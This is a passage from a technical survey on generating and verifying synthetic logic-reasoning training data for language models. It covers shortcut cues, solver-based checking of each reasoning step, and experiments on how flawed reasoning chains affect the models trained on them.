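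A developer can look for such cues by training a simple classifier on the statements without their premises. If it beats chance, the statements alone reveal something about the labels. When Juran and colleagues tested their own problems this way, the classifier was right 48 per cent of the time, against 33 per cent by chance. This happened because their generator could not refute general statements. Adding two rules of inference lowered the classifier's accuracy to 39 per cent.

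*Certify What You Plant* mainly studies another kind of shortcut, a proof that bypasses the one the dataset's author intended. If a program writes a five-step proof and publishes its premises as a problem, the problem can be solved in five steps, but it might also be solvable in two. Juran and colleagues call a step mandatory if every possible proof contains it. Even Mara's problem has no mandatory step if the rules allow two general statements to be combined. One proof first derives that Mara can read music. Another first derives that all violinists passed the theory test and then applies this to Mara. Both proofs take two steps, and they have no step in common. For a chain of five implications, the same rules allow 42 different proofs.

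They measured this in existing datasets by translating the problems into formal rules, then removing one step at a time and checking whether the goal was still provable. FLD×2 is a later version of the FLD dataset, and ZebraLogic consists of grid puzzles whose clues determine, for example, who lives in which house. The figures are averages, and the last row is for problems they built themselves.

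| Dataset | Stated steps | Smallest proof | Mandatory steps | Problems with no mandatory step |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ProofWriter, depth 5 | 5 | 5.05 | 4.74 | 0.7% |
| FLD×2, depth 5 | 5 | 3.08 | 2.08 | 18% |
| ZebraLogic, single cells | – | at most 3.48 | 0.84 | 71% |
| Their own, propositional | 13.31 | 13.31 | 13.31 | 0% |

Part of the gap for FLD×2 arises because the dataset counts applying a general statement to an individual as a separate step and the audit doesn't. Without those steps, the stated length is 4.35. The number of mandatory steps also depends on which rules of inference are permitted, though adding rules can only lower it. In ProverQA, 8 per cent of the easy problems, 30 per cent of the medium ones and 54 per cent of the hard ones could be solved with fewer premises than the stored chain cites.

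A shorter proof is a much smaller problem for the answer filter than a cue in the wording. A chain that uses a shorter proof is still valid, so it doesn't increase the share of invalid chains, and a developer who rejects chains for differing from the stored proof will discard good data. The risk is that the developer will believe the kept chains demonstrate five-step reasoning when many needed only two or three steps.

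Removing such shortcuts did not clearly improve training in the one experiment that tested this directly. Juran and colleagues trained the small model Qwen3-0.6B on problems of the same stated length, in which either most steps or only a few were mandatory. At first, training on problems with many mandatory steps seemed to work better, by 11 points on one test. But those problems also had a stronger link between negation and the label. When the researchers balanced negation, they found no reliable difference on any test across 14 repetitions. The model learned only to predict labels, so the experiment doesn't show whether mandatory steps matter when a model learns from written chains.

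Clear wording also helps, by raising $p$. FLD×2 often expresses a general rule with "something that ..." where a reader would expect "everything that ...", and models treated these sentences as statements about one particular thing. Changing only that word in 161 problems raised the accuracy of gpt-oss-120b from 59 to 66 per cent, although the uncertainty range for the increase extends down to zero.

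A developer who has recorded how many samples agreed with the label can also choose problems after sampling, for example by keeping a True-or-False problem only if at least seven of its eight chains reach the label. With $c = 0.5$, a problem with $p = 0.95$ meets this condition 98 per cent of the time, and one with $p = 0.05$ only 5 per cent. The rule therefore removes nearly all of the hardest problems, from which a model could learn the most. It also relies on the teacher making different mistakes each time. If the teacher reverses "all choir members can read music" in every sample, all eight chains will state that Mara is in the choir and end in True.

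## Checking each reasoning step

The pass rate gives a rough estimate of how many invalid chains a filtered dataset contains, but it doesn't identify them. Finding the invalid chains requires checking their steps. People can read the steps, a language model can judge them, a program can compare several chains for the same problem, or a model can translate each step into formal logic for a solver to test.

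| Method | Catches | Misses | Main cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human reading | Fallacies, misread premises, ambiguous wording | Errors that readers skim past because the conclusion looks right | Minutes of skilled work per chain |
| Language model as judge | Many fallacies and misreadings, with no translation needed | Plausible errors, missing conditions, mistakes the judge would also make | About one model call per step |
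| Agreement between chains | Errors that appear in only one chain | Errors that several chains share | Several chains per problem, plus merging |
| Solver | Every step whose formula does not follow | Errors hidden by a wrong translation | One translation per step or chain; the solver takes seconds at most |

### Human readers and model judges

Human readers understand ordinary language, but even careful ones miss errors. People wrote and cross-checked P-FOLIO, a collection of proofs for FOLIO. Ansari and Liza (2026), in *Verifying Human-Written Reasoning References*, later tested 1,305 of its steps with Z3 and found 21 in which the human reasoning was wrong. In one problem, a premise is that the Harry Styles song "As It Was" is not both classical music that Max listens to and from the 12th century. The proof concludes that the song is neither, but the premise rules out only the combination.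 The mistake is probably easy to overlook because the song is obviously not from the 12th century.

Reading every chain is rarely practical, but a random sample can be used to estimate the share that are invalid. If a reader finds no invalid chain among $n$ random ones, the true share is below about $3/n$ with 95 per cent confidence. So even if a reader checks 100 chains, misses nothing and finds them all valid, about 3 per cent of the dataset could still be invalid. Hiding the label and the answer line may help readers stay alert.

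A language model can read many reasoning chains, but early models were poor judges of whole chains. *Deductive Verification of Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (Ling, Fang and colleagues, 2023) tested GPT-3.5 on valid and faulty chains from six datasets, four of them mathematical and none a logic dataset. The model accepted 97 per cent of the valid chains but caught only 7 per cent of the faulty ones. Its average accuracy was 52 per cent, about the same as guessing.

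In the next test, each step in a chain listed the numbers of the statements it relied on. GPT-3.5 judged one step at a time and was given only those statements. It accepted 85 per cent of the valid chains and rejected 54 per cent of the faulty ones, for an average accuracy of 69 per cent. When it was given all the earlier statements at each step, the average fell to 57 per cent. Irrelevant statements apparently made it less accurate, which is another reason to have the teacher cite its premises.

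The same model wrote and checked the chains, so it could miss its own errors when checking them. In one problem, Melanie has 10 quarters and 17 pennies, and the question is how many pennies she ends up with. GPT-3.5 converted the quarters into 250 pennies, and the check missed the mistake. A judge from a different model family may make fewer of the same mistakes.

Newer judges are better but still miss many errors. In the pilot study by Ling, Liu and colleagues, four recent models checked mathematics solutions without seeing the answer. They located the first error in 71 to 77 per cent of the solutions with unsound steps, but in only 48 to 59 per cent of the group that includes missing conditions. Most of the four models were small and cheap, so the strongest current ones may do better.

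### Testing a step with a solver

A solver replaces the judge's opinion with a search for a counterexample. Let $S$ be the statements a step relies on and $c$ its conclusion. The solver adds the negation of $c$ to $S$ and looks for a situation in which everything is true:

$$S \models c \quad\text{if and only if}\quad S \cup \{\neg c\}\ \text{is unsatisfiable.}$$

The left side means "$S$ implies $c$", and "unsatisfiable" means that no such situation exists. Here is the Z3 test for the step "Mara is in the choir". It is as permissive as possible because it allows the step to use all four premises.

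```
(declare-sort Person 0)
(declare-const mara Person)
(declare-fun Violinist (Person) Bool)
(declare-fun Reads (Person) Bool)
(declare-fun Passed (Person) Bool)
(declare-fun Choir (Person) Bool)

(assert (forall ((x Person)) (=> (Violinist x) (Reads x))))  ; premise 1
(assert (forall ((x Person)) (=> (Reads x) (Passed x))))     ; premise 2
(assert (forall ((x Person)) (=> (Choir x) (Reads x))))      ; premise 3
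(assert (Violinist mara))                                    ; premise 4
(assert (not (Choir mara)))                                  ; negated step
(check-sat)
(get-model)
```

Z3 returns "sat", which means that the premises can be true while the step is false, and it prints a situation that shows this. The simplest such countermodel contains only one person:

| | Violinist | Reads music | Passed the test | In the choir |
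|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mara | yes | yes | yes | no |

Premises 1, 2 and 4 are true here, and premise 3 is true because there are no choir members to violate it. The step is therefore invalid. If the negated step is `(not (Reads mara))` instead, Z3 returns "unsat", so "Mara can read music" is valid.

Asserting `(Choir mara)` instead of its negation also gives "sat", so the premises neither prove nor disprove that Mara is in the choir. A checker that tests only for contradictions would therefore accept the step.

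The checker also has to test whether the supporting statements are consistent with each other, because contradictory statements imply any conclusion. If a chain contains both "Mara cannot read music" and "Mara can read music", those two statements together imply that she passed, that she failed and that she sings in the choir.

The choice of solver depends on the problems. The solver-selection prompt in *SymbolLKG* (2026) assigns simple if-then rules to Pyke, proofs in first-order logic to Prover9, and arithmetic, ordering and grid puzzles to Z3. Running the solver takes little time. Ansari and Liza limited Z3 to five seconds per query, and it reached a verdict every time.

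### Which premises the checker may use

With citations added, the flawed solution reads:

> Step 1. Mara is a violinist (premise 4) and all violinists can read music (premise 1), so Mara can read music.
>
> Step 2. Mara can read music (step 1) and all choir members can read music (premise 3), so Mara is in the choir.
>
> Step 3. All choir members can read music (premise 3) and everyone who can read music passed the theory test (premise 2), so all choir members passed.
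>
> Step 4. Mara is in the choir (step 2) and all choir members passed (step 3), so Mara passed.

The verdict on step 4 depends on which statements the checker may use. If it assumes that every cited line is true, it accepts the step, because choir membership would guarantee a pass. If it withdraws step 2 after that step fails, it rejects step 4, because only step 3 is left, and step 3 applies only to choir members, which Mara may not be. If it may use all four premises, it accepts step 4, because premises 4, 1 and 2 prove that Mara passed.

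The last option can accept a step that relies on an uncited premise. That does no harm here, because step 2 fails anyway. But the teacher could leave out step 2 and write, "All choir members passed the theory test (premises 3 and 2), so Mara passed." A checker with all the premises finds nothing wrong with the new chain, but one with only premises 2 and 3 finds a countermodel, in which Mara is outside the choir, cannot read music and failed the test.

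Ansari and Liza measured how often this choice matters in human-written proofs. Of the 1,305 steps they tested, 230 did not follow from the lines they cited, but 191 of those did follow from the full set of premises. The two rules therefore disagree on 15 per cent of the steps.

Many such steps have incomplete citations rather than bad reasoning. In one problem, premise 1 states that Heinrich Schmidt was a German politician, and premise 2 states that he sat in two parliaments. The proof concludes that some German politician sat in both, but cites only premise 2. A strict checker rejects this step even though the omission is harmless. A more lenient checker accepts it, but also accepts conclusions that the teacher reached for the wrong reason. A developer can send these steps back to the teacher for corrected citations and check them again.

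Only 202 of the 386 human-written proofs passed every strict test. The causes of failure included incomplete citations, references to missing lines, and steps that the translator could not express. Applying the same standard to generated chains would probably reject many valid ones.

### Translation errors and missing background knowledge

A solver tests formulas, so its verdict is only as good as the translation. Thatikonda, Han and colleagues (2024), in *Strategies for Improving NL-to-FOL Translation with LLMs*, distinguish errors of syntax from errors of meaning. A missing bracket makes the solver stop with an error message, but a wrong quantifier usually doesn't. They give a mistranslation of "all rabbits have fur":

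$$\exists x\,(\text{Rabbit}(x) \rightarrow \text{HasFur}(x))$$

This formula means "there is something that has fur if it is a rabbit", which is true if anything exists that is not a rabbit. Prover9 accepts it without reporting an error.

An error of meaning can make a fallacy look valid. Suppose the translator reverses premise 3 to "everyone who can read music is in the choir". Z3 then accepts the invalid step 2, which concludes that Mara is in the choir. It also rejects the valid step 3, because the premises no longer imply that choir members can read music.

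Comparing the solver's final answer with the label would not reveal the mistake, because the reversed premise still leads to True. Thatikonda and colleagues used this comparison to filter GPT-4o's translations of 15,000 ProofWriter problems and kept about 70 per cent. The comparison removes many bad translations, but it can keep a wrong translation that produces the correct label, just as filtering reasoning chains by their final answers can keep a chain with a wrong step.

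Ansari and Liza used OpenAI's o3-mini as the translator and told it to translate wrong steps exactly as written, because correcting a step would hide the error from the solver. They read 50 of the translations that had passed and judged 46 faithful. They also examined the 39 steps that did not follow even from the full premises. The reasoning was wrong in 21. The other 18 were sound, but the translation was wrong in 11 and the formulas stored in the dataset were wrong in 7. In one of those 7, the formula for the premise that Bob is a businessman recorded only that he is a business person, so Z3 rejected the step "Bob is a businessman".

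Formulas supplied with a dataset also need checking. Ansari and Liza found that in 354 of 763 FOLIO problems labeled True or False, the supplied formulas did not imply the label, often because the conclusion and the premises used different names for the same thing. They could not explain 146 of these cases. *Do LLMs Really Struggle at NL-FOL Translation?* (2025) cites an earlier finding of errors in about 11 per cent of FOLIO's original validation set.

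Missing background knowledge causes a different kind of false alarm. Suppose a text says that Charlie was born in 2005, and a chain concludes that he is at most 18 in 2023. The step is reasonable, but a solver cannot derive it without a rule that connects birth years with ages. In *VeriCoT*, Feng, Weir and colleagues (2025) have a language model supply the missing rule as an explicit premise. Z3 then tests the step again, and a second model call judges whether the new premise is acceptable. A step can fail because it lacks acceptable support, because it contradicts earlier statements, or because the model cannot translate it.

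On ProofWriter, 45.2 per cent of the chains written by Claude 3.5 Sonnet passed the check. Of those, 94.1 per cent had the correct answer, compared with 75.8 per cent of all chains. But a third of all chains failed the check despite having the correct answer, and Feng and colleagues do not report how many of those were really invalid. A ProofWriter proof should not use added knowledge, so the checker should accept only premises given in the problem.

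The check also produces feedback for repairs. When Claude was shown the results and rewrote its failed chains, the pass rate rose from 45.2 to 60.1 per cent, though the share of correct answers fell slightly, to 74.1 per cent. Feng and colleagues also trained the 7-billion-parameter model Qwen2.5 on Claude's chains. It scored 47.3 per cent on ProofWriter after training on randomly chosen chains and 51.1 per cent after training on chains that had passed. The random chains had not been filtered for correct answers, so the difference may simply reflect the larger share of correct answers among the chains that had passed.

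### Agreement between several chains

Comparing chains requires no formal translation. Ling, Liu and colleagues assume that correct steps recur across independent chains while errors vary. Their method, CRAFT, works as follows:

1. The model writes five chains for a problem, at temperatures from 0.4 to 1.0 where it allows this setting.
2. A program collects the words that many steps share and removes any step with unusually few of them.
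3. A model turns each chain into a graph, with steps as nodes and logical links as edges.
4. A program merges the five graphs and deletes links with too little support.
5. The model writes a new chain by following the merged graph from the premises to the conclusion.

The weight of a link $e$ is

$$W(e) = \frac{1}{5}\sum_{\text{chains with } e}\big(0.7\,\text{conf}(e) + 0.3\,J(e)\big),$$

where $\text{conf}(e)$ is the model's stated confidence in the link and $J(e)$ is the share of words that the two steps have in common. Both lie between 0 and 1, and the program deletes links below 0.3. A link that appears in one chain can reach at most 0.2, so it always disappears. A link in two chains can reach 0.4, so two chains out of five are enough for a shared error to survive.

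With GPT-5.4-nano, the method raised accuracy from 77.0 to 83.0 per cent on 500 FLD problems and from 84.6 to 96.2 per cent on 500 ProofWriter problems. The new chains were also less than half as long. Most of the ProofWriter gain must come from rewriting the chain in an orderly form and from an extra pass the method makes on this dataset, rather than from agreement between chains. In a separate run on ProofWriter, the method scored 97.2 per cent with five chains and 97.8 per cent with only one, which had no others to agree with. On FLD, five chains beat one by 4.4 points.

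No solver tested the new chains. The quality scores came from ROSCOE, which cannot establish validity, and every problem had only two possible labels.

Ling, Liu and colleagues acknowledge that consensus can amplify an error that many chains share. If four of the five chains reverse premise 3, the merged chain will put Mara in the choir. The fifth chain may correctly go from reading music to passing the test, but the program deletes that link because only one chain contains it. Comparing words doesn't help either, because "all choir members can read music" and "everyone who can read music is in the choir" use nearly the same words. Agreement therefore works better for removing occasional slips than for finding mistakes the teacher model makes habitually.

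### Checking steps during generation

A checker can also intervene while the model is writing. *Certified Deductive Reasoning with Language Models* (Poesia, Gandhi and colleagues, 2024) introduces LogicGuide, a system that prevents invalid steps. The model first writes the premises as formulas. Before each conclusion, a theorem-proving program lists everything that follows from the existing formulas in one step, and the model can choose only from this list. After "Mara can read music", the list would contain "Mara passed the theory test" but not "Mara is in the choir".

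The guarantee applies only after the translation. LLaMA 13B, a 2023 model, sometimes wrote "the dog sees the cat" in two incompatible ways, so it could not use one conclusion in the next step. Such errors usually left the model unable to continue, and guided models derived a wrong answer in only 1.6 per cent of their solutions. They declined to answer 78 per cent of the time when the list was empty, whereas unguided models usually guessed.

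Poesia and colleagues used this system to test whether certified steps matter in self-training. LLaMA 13B attempted 200 True-or-False problems from PrOntoQA, trained on its successful reasoning chains and repeated the cycle. Without the guide, training on all chains with correct answers brought no meaningful improvement. With the guide, the same approach raised accuracy from 72 to 80 per cent after one round, although some of these chains still ended in a guess. Training only on answers with a certified proof raised accuracy to as much as 86 per cent.

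The two guided runs are the best comparison because they differ only in the filter. The experiment was small and the model weak, but the result fits the arithmetic of True-or-False labels. Poesia and colleagues also fine-tuned GPT-3.5 Turbo on 120 correct solutions to problems written by a program, then tested it on ReClor without the guide. The model scored 52.5 per cent before training, 58.3 per cent after training on unguided solutions and 65 per cent after training on guided ones.

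*SymStep* (Usmanova, Gao and colleagues, 2026) checks one claim at a time in grid puzzles. The model generates a claim, such as "Alice's pet is the cat." A program keeps a table of the remaining possibilities, removes the cat from everyone else's row and fills in any cell with only one option left. If the claim leaves a cell with no options, the program reports the contradiction and the model tries again.

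This program tests whether a claim is consistent with the claims it has already accepted, not whether the clues imply it, so a lucky guess passes, as "Mara is in the choir" would in a similar check. The output is a list of conclusions without reasons, and it would need explanations before a student could learn from it. Usmanova and colleagues used the method only to solve puzzles, not to create training data.

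On 35 small puzzles from ZebraLogic, Claude Haiku solved none with an ordinary reasoning chain and 80 per cent with SymStep. When the program also pointed out the unsolved cell with the fewest options, the model solved 97 per cent. The zero looks suspicious, because the smallest puzzles have only eight possible solutions, and Usmanova and colleagues mention a parsing problem in their baseline results for another model. A separate test on six puzzles, with three runs each, is more informative. The model solved all of them with hints alone, but only 72 per cent with checking alone. It rarely contradicted itself, but without hints it sometimes repeated steps without making progress. Most of the benefit therefore came from the hints rather than from catching errors.

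*LogicTrack* (2026) instead tests whether each step is implied, using the same counterexample search that Z3 performs above, and adds a model judge to assess whether the written explanation is grounded. In *Learning to Generate Formally Verifiable Step-by-Step Logic Reasoning via Structured Formal Intermediaries* (2026), the model itself writes the formula, the lines the formula depends on, and the rule applied. Solvers can also supply the reward in reinforcement learning, as in *Rewarding Novel Deductions*.

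### ORACLE

Yang, Wan and Wang (2026), in *ORACLE*, combine few-shot prompting, a solver and a model judge in one procedure for generating training data. It starts with two hand-written worked examples in a fixed template. Each step has six fields, which for the first step about Mara could read:

| Field | Content |
|---|---|
| Query | Can Mara read music? |
| Facts | Mara is a violinist. |
| Rule | If someone is a violinist, they can read music. |
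| Revision | Are this fact and this rule suitable and sufficient? |
| Revision result | Yes, no change. |
| Reasoning result | Mara can read music. |

The model writes chains in this form for many problems. A first filter keeps the chains that follow the template exactly and end in the correct answer, and the model trains on them to learn the format.

The trained model then builds new chains through a search. At each stage it proposes nine next steps, and the program keeps the best three and continues with three more from each. The original model translates every proposed step for Pyke. If Pyke can execute the step, the step gets 3 points and Pyke's conclusion goes into the reasoning result. If not, the language model judges whether the step is correct, and the step gets 2 points if it is and none if it isn't. In both cases the language model also judges whether the step is feasible, which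 adds 5 points or none.

These weights give the solver little influence. A step scores 8 if Pyke executes it and the model considers it feasible, and 7 if Pyke cannot execute it but the model approves it on both counts. A step that the model considers feasible scores 5 even if it fails both other tests, while an executed step that the model considers unfeasible scores 3.

Complete chains with correct answers become data for supervised fine-tuning. The search also produces preference pairs, each consisting of a step that Pyke executed in a successful chain and an alternative that failed at the same point. Direct preference optimization then trains the model to make the executed step more probable relative to the failed one. Yang and colleagues used 12,000 chains and 2,000 pairs.

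They compared the result with ordinary answer filtering, using six chains per problem and four worked examples in the prompt. They also ran ORACLE without the solver. The table gives the percentage of correct answers on ProofWriter.

| Model | Prompt only, four examples | Answer filtering | ORACLE without Pyke | Full ORACLE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 60.3 | 62.0 | 67.0 | 67.5 |
| Mistral-7B | 50.5 | 53.6 | 63.8 | 64.5 |
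| Qwen-2.5-7B | 63.8 | 63.5 | 68.0 | 68.2 |

ORACLE beat answer filtering by 5.5, 10.9 and 4.7 points, but removing its solver, Pyke, lowered accuracy by only 0.5, 0.7 and 0.2 points. The largest drop across all three models and six datasets was 1.9 points, for Llama on StrategyQA. In three of the 18 cases, accuracy was slightly higher without the solver.

Nearly all of the ProofWriter gain must therefore come from the template, the model's own judgments, the search or the preference training. Removing the search or the preference training alone also changed the ProofWriter scores by less than a point. Yang and colleagues did not test the procedure without the template or without the model's judgments, so these remain the most likely sources. The figures count only correct answers, so the solver may still have improved the steps in ways the table doesn't show.

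The solver, Pyke, might have contributed more if it had tested more of the steps. In a sample of 1,000 ProofWriter steps from each model, it could execute only 45 to 52 per cent after the first round of training. On PrOntoQA, it executed 58 to 83 per cent. LogicGuide's best result came from training only on certified answers, whereas ORACLE keeps unexecuted steps if the model accepts them.

Execution is also a weaker test than it sounds, because Pyke applies the model's own rule to the model's own facts. If the rule field contains "If someone can read music, they are in the choir," Pyke will correctly conclude that Mara, who can read music, is in the choir. Only the model's own revision and feasibility judgment can catch a bad rule like this, since the final answer will still match the label.

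A step that fails to execute isn't necessarily invalid. Yang and colleagues examined 50 failed ProofWriter steps from Llama and attributed 60 per cent of the failures to bad translation. In the rest, the model had written facts or rules that were too complex or badly formed to translate. A preference pair may therefore contrast a step that was easy to translate with one that was hard, and both may be valid. Developers who build such pairs should record whether the solver found a countermodel or could not process the step, and use only steps with a countermodel as the rejected half of a pair.

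## How flawed chains affect the accuracy of the trained model

Checking steps takes a lot of work and discards chains that might have helped train the student model, so whether it is worthwhile depends on how much flawed chains harm the student. They often reduce the accuracy of its final answers only slightly, and some students answered most questions correctly after training on chains that made no sense. But most of this evidence comes from mathematics and code, and it does not show whether the student's own steps are valid.

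### Chains compared with labels alone

A developer can train the student on problems and labels alone, so flawed chains are useful only if they make the student more accurate than that. *Rationales Are Not Silver Bullets* (Zhu, Xu and colleagues, 2025) compared training with and without chains on 18 datasets. GPT-3.5 wrote the chains, making up to ten attempts at each problem until one reached the label. LLaMA-2-7B then trained on 20,000 examples from each dataset, either with the chains or with the labels alone.

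Chains raised the student's accuracy by more than 40 points on all four mathematics datasets and also helped on two sets of school science questions. The student did worse with chains than without on 11 of the other 12 datasets, which cover tasks such as judging the sentiment of a review, recognizing a paraphrase and working out what a pronoun refers to. None of the datasets tests formal logic, but two require the student to decide whether one sentence follows from another, and it did worse with chains on at least one of them.

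The researchers also trained students on blank chains, strings of meaningless tokens as long as the real chains. These students did about as well as those trained on answers alone, so the content of the chains caused the damage, not their length. The researchers examined 100 cases where only the student trained on chains was wrong and judged its reasoning illogical in 57. On an easy task, a student that must write out its reasoning before answering has more chances to make a mistake.

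The chains helped more on harder datasets. According to the line the researchers fitted to their results, chains will probably lower a student's score if training on answers alone already gets it above about 84 per cent. (The printed formula has a positive slope, but the other results require a negative one.) A student trained on answers alone could easily score above that level on a True-or-False dataset whose wording gives the labels away, as the negations in ProofWriter do.

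Xie and colleagues made the same comparison on Knights and Knaves puzzles, using valid chains written by their program. They fine-tuned GPT-4o-mini on 10,000 puzzles with eight people each. Training on answers alone raised its accuracy on new eight-person puzzles from almost zero to 52 per cent. Training on chains generally worked better, except on two-person puzzles, where the student sometimes looped through assumptions and contradictions without reaching a conclusion. The smaller Llama-3-8B struggled to learn from chains when it had 1,000 puzzles or fewer. Even valid chains therefore don't help every student, so it makes sense to train one on answers alone as a baseline.

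### Chains that end in the wrong answer

In *Shape of Thought*, Chandra, Agrawal and colleagues (2025) trained smaller models on the chains that an answer filter throws away. Gemma-2-27B wrote 64 solutions to each problem, and the researchers kept one with the correct final answer and one with a wrong final answer. They fine-tuned the smaller models on one of these two sets or on solutions written by people. The table gives the percentage of correct answers on new problems. In Countdown, the task is to combine three or four given numbers into a target number, and no human solutions exist.

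| Student and test | Human-written | Model-written, wrong answer | Model-written, correct answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2-2B, GSM8K | 29 | 40 | 38 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, GSM8K | 39 | 59 | 58 |
| Gemma-2-2B, MATH | 17 | 19 | 23 |
| Gemma-2-9B, MATH | 30 | 32 | 34 |
| Gemma-2-2B, Countdown | – | 16 | 36 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, Countdown | – | 21 | 38 |

Models trained on chains with wrong answers scored higher than models trained on human-written solutions in every comparison. On MATH, a set of competition problems, the margin is only 2 points, or ten problems out of 500, and the reported scores are the best from each training run. The human solutions are also a weak baseline. Before any training, Gemma-2-2B scored 17 per cent on MATH with four worked examples in the prompt, and training on the human solutions did not improve on that.

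A single mistake can make a chain's answer wrong even if the rest of the chain is fine. Chandra and colleagues read ten of Gemma's chains with wrong answers and ten with correct answers. Six of those with wrong answers had only minor problems, while four of those with correct answers were fundamentally flawed. The samples are small, but they show why comparing chains with wrong and correct answers is not the same as comparing invalid and valid chains.

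In one example, someone has to choose four courses out of six, including English and at least one of two mathematics courses, algebra and geometry. The chain correctly counts three programs that contain both algebra and geometry. It then counts the same three programs again under algebra and a third time under geometry, for a total of 9. The correct total is also 9, because three programs include only algebra and three include only geometry, so a filter that checks only the final answer would keep this chain.

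In a cleaner test, Chandra and colleagues had Gemma write completely flawed chains, with invented formulas and false lemmas, and mixed them with chains that reached the correct answer. Gemma-2-2B scored 23 per cent on MATH when trained on no flawed chains, 18 per cent when a quarter of the chains were flawed, 14 per cent with half, 12 per cent with three quarters and 8 per cent when all were flawed. They describe the 18 per cent score as tolerance because it roughly equals the score with human solutions, but it is more than a fifth lower than the score with no flawed chains. The flawed chains also ended in wrong answers, so this experiment doesn't measure the harm from flawed chains that pass a filter.

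Training on chains with correct answers helps most on Countdown. A Countdown answer is an arithmetic expression, which is hard to find by luck, so filtering by the answer removes many bad chains. Student models trained on chains with correct answers scored about twice as high as those trained on the other chains.

### Swapped and shuffled chains

*Correct Answers, Invalid Traces* damages the chains much more thoroughly. Its students are small models with 124 million parameters, trained from scratch on program-generated, school-level word problems. The training problems need up to 15 operations, and the longest test problems need 23. Every answer is a whole number from 0 to 22, and zeros are so common that a student could score about 15 per cent by always answering 0.

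In the swapped version, each training problem has its own correct answer but a different problem's chain. This keeps the format and typical wording of a chain while removing everything relevant to the problem. In the shuffled version, a program scrambles the tokens in the first part of each chain and leaves the rest intact. The scrambled part keeps its names and numbers but is unreadable. The table gives the percentage of correct answers.

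| Training chains | Up to 15 operations | Exactly 15 | 20 | 23 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Valid | 100.0 | 98.8 | 83.3 | 58.0 |
| First 10% of sentences shuffled | 99.9 | 98.5 | 83.9 | 60.1 |
| First 30% shuffled | 98.6 | 74.9 | 43.5 | 27.8 |
| First 50% shuffled | 93.5 | 42.9 | 18.4 | 15.0 |
| All shuffled | 66.6 | 4.8 | 1.8 | 1.2 |
| Swapped | 81.7 | 19.9 | 16.5 | 17.4 |
| No chain | 87.6 | 24.7 | 18.0 | 17.7 |

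The student trained on swapped chains scored 82 per cent, while one trained on answers alone scored 88 per cent, so the swapped chains made accuracy slightly worse. Most of the 82 per cent came from short problems. The student solved nearly every problem with up to four operations, but 30 per cent of those with 11 operations and 20 per cent of those with 15. It had learned to work out short problems without using the chain. On problems longer than those in training, it did hardly better than always answering 0. Using swapped chains with the same number of operations as the problem made no difference.

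A student trained on chains with 30 per cent of their sentences shuffled solved 75 per cent of the problems with 15 operations, compared with 25 per cent for the student trained without chains. None of the chains the first student wrote passed the program's check, because it had learned to write the shuffled part too. Chains can therefore improve accuracy even when they are invalid. *Correct Answers, Invalid Traces* cites similar work in which models planning routes through mazes gave correct answers with invalid chains.

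Shuffling reduces accuracy mainly on long problems. In the 30 per cent version, accuracy fell from 100.0 to 98.6 per cent on problems like those in training, but by more than half on problems with 23 operations. A developer who tested only on problems like those in training might therefore underestimate how much validity matters.

The percentages in the table are shares of sentences. Measured in tokens, the program scrambled 21 per cent of the text in the 10 per cent version and 29 per cent in the 30 per cent version, so the difference in accuracy looks too large for the difference in scrambled text. Rounding probably explains this. The program scrambles whole sentences, so even a short chain loses one, which raises the average. A chain with 15 sentences loses about two in the 10 per cent version and about five in the 30 per cent version. The opening sentences often just copy numbers from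 the problem, where the student can find them again, but five sentences will usually include results that later steps need.

### Corrupted chains in logic puzzles

Xie and colleagues ran the most direct test on logic problems. They corrupted the chains for Knights and Knaves puzzles but left the answers correct, so an answer filter would have kept every chain. In one version, they replaced a random step in each chain with a step from another puzzle, changing the names to fit. In another, they shuffled the steps of each chain. They then fine-tuned GPT-4o-mini on each version.

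The student model became better at new logic puzzles even when every training chain was corrupted. But it learned more slowly from chains with one wrong step than from clean ones, and it ended up less accurate. Shuffling the steps did more harm than making one step wrong.

The correct answers may explain much of the improvement, as Xie and colleagues suggest. A True or False label is much less informative than a full list of roles, so flawed chains may harm a student trained on True-or-False problems more than this experiment indicates.

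Tolerance of wrong answers was also limited. When Xie and colleagues trained GPT-4o-mini on five-person puzzles without chains, it still improved with up to half of the answers wrong. When all the answers were wrong, it did not improve, and it became worse at easier puzzles.

The order of the steps mattered more than the correctness of any one step. Chandra and colleagues cite a study of long chains by Li and colleagues (2025). Its title states that structure matters and content does not, which fits this result. The distinction between structure and content is less clear in a proof, where the order of the steps is part of the logic. If "Mara passed the theory test" comes before "Mara can read music", the first statement has no support yet, even though both are true.

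### Isolated slips and errors that carry forward

*Understanding the Effect of Noise in LLM Training Data* (Havrilla and Iyer, 2024) compares arithmetic errors that stay in one step with errors that affect later steps. In the sum 47 + 38, for example, the units add to 15, so the chain should write down 5 and carry 1. If it states that the carry is 4 but still adds the tens with a carry of 1, the error stays in that step. If it adds the tens using the wrong carry, it gets 4 + 3 + 4 = 11 tens and a final answer of 115.

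A program produced isolated slips by writing a correct chain and then changing random digits in it. It produced errors that carry forward by changing numbers during the calculation, so that everything computed from them was also wrong. The student model, Pythia-410m, an older model with 410 million parameters, learned to add numbers with up to ten digits and to find the median of a list.

When errors did not carry into later steps, the student model learned addition perfectly even with 70 per cent of the digits in every chain wrong, though it learned nothing at 90 per cent. Errors that carried forward did more harm, even at lower rates. The student could not reliably learn the median task once the program changed more than 30 per cent of the numbers, and it failed on every task above 50 per cent.

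Havrilla and Iyer suggest that the student can recover from an isolated error because other earlier steps are still correct, whereas an error that carries forward spoils those steps too. Digit frequencies may also explain the result. If a changed digit is equally likely to become any of the other nine, then with 70 per cent of digits changed, the correct digit still appears 30 per cent of the time and each wrong digit about 8 per cent, so a student that picks the most probable digit will be right. With 90 per cent changed, all ten digits are equally common, so the student cannot learn which is correct.

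The program also deleted random lines from the addition chains, which resembles skipping steps in a proof. Accuracy fell to 60 per cent when every chain was missing three quarters of its lines, but it was 91 per cent when only the answer remained. Irregular step sizes were thus worse than no chain at all, which is a good reason to ask the teacher for steps of a consistent size.

An answer filter would catch most errors that carry forward in arithmetic, because they change the result, but it misses many of them in logic. One example is the error in the flawed solution about Mara, which uses her supposed place in the choir to conclude that she passed. Errors that carry forward are the more harmful kind in these experiments, and a developer working on logic tasks is more likely to leave them in the data.

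### Valid steps, familiar style or extra computation

Flawed chains may help because most of their steps are valid. The flawed solution about Mara, for example, has only one invalid step, and the student also learns from the valid steps. The experiment with completely flawed chains supports this explanation, because accuracy fell steadily as the share of sound reasoning in the data decreased.

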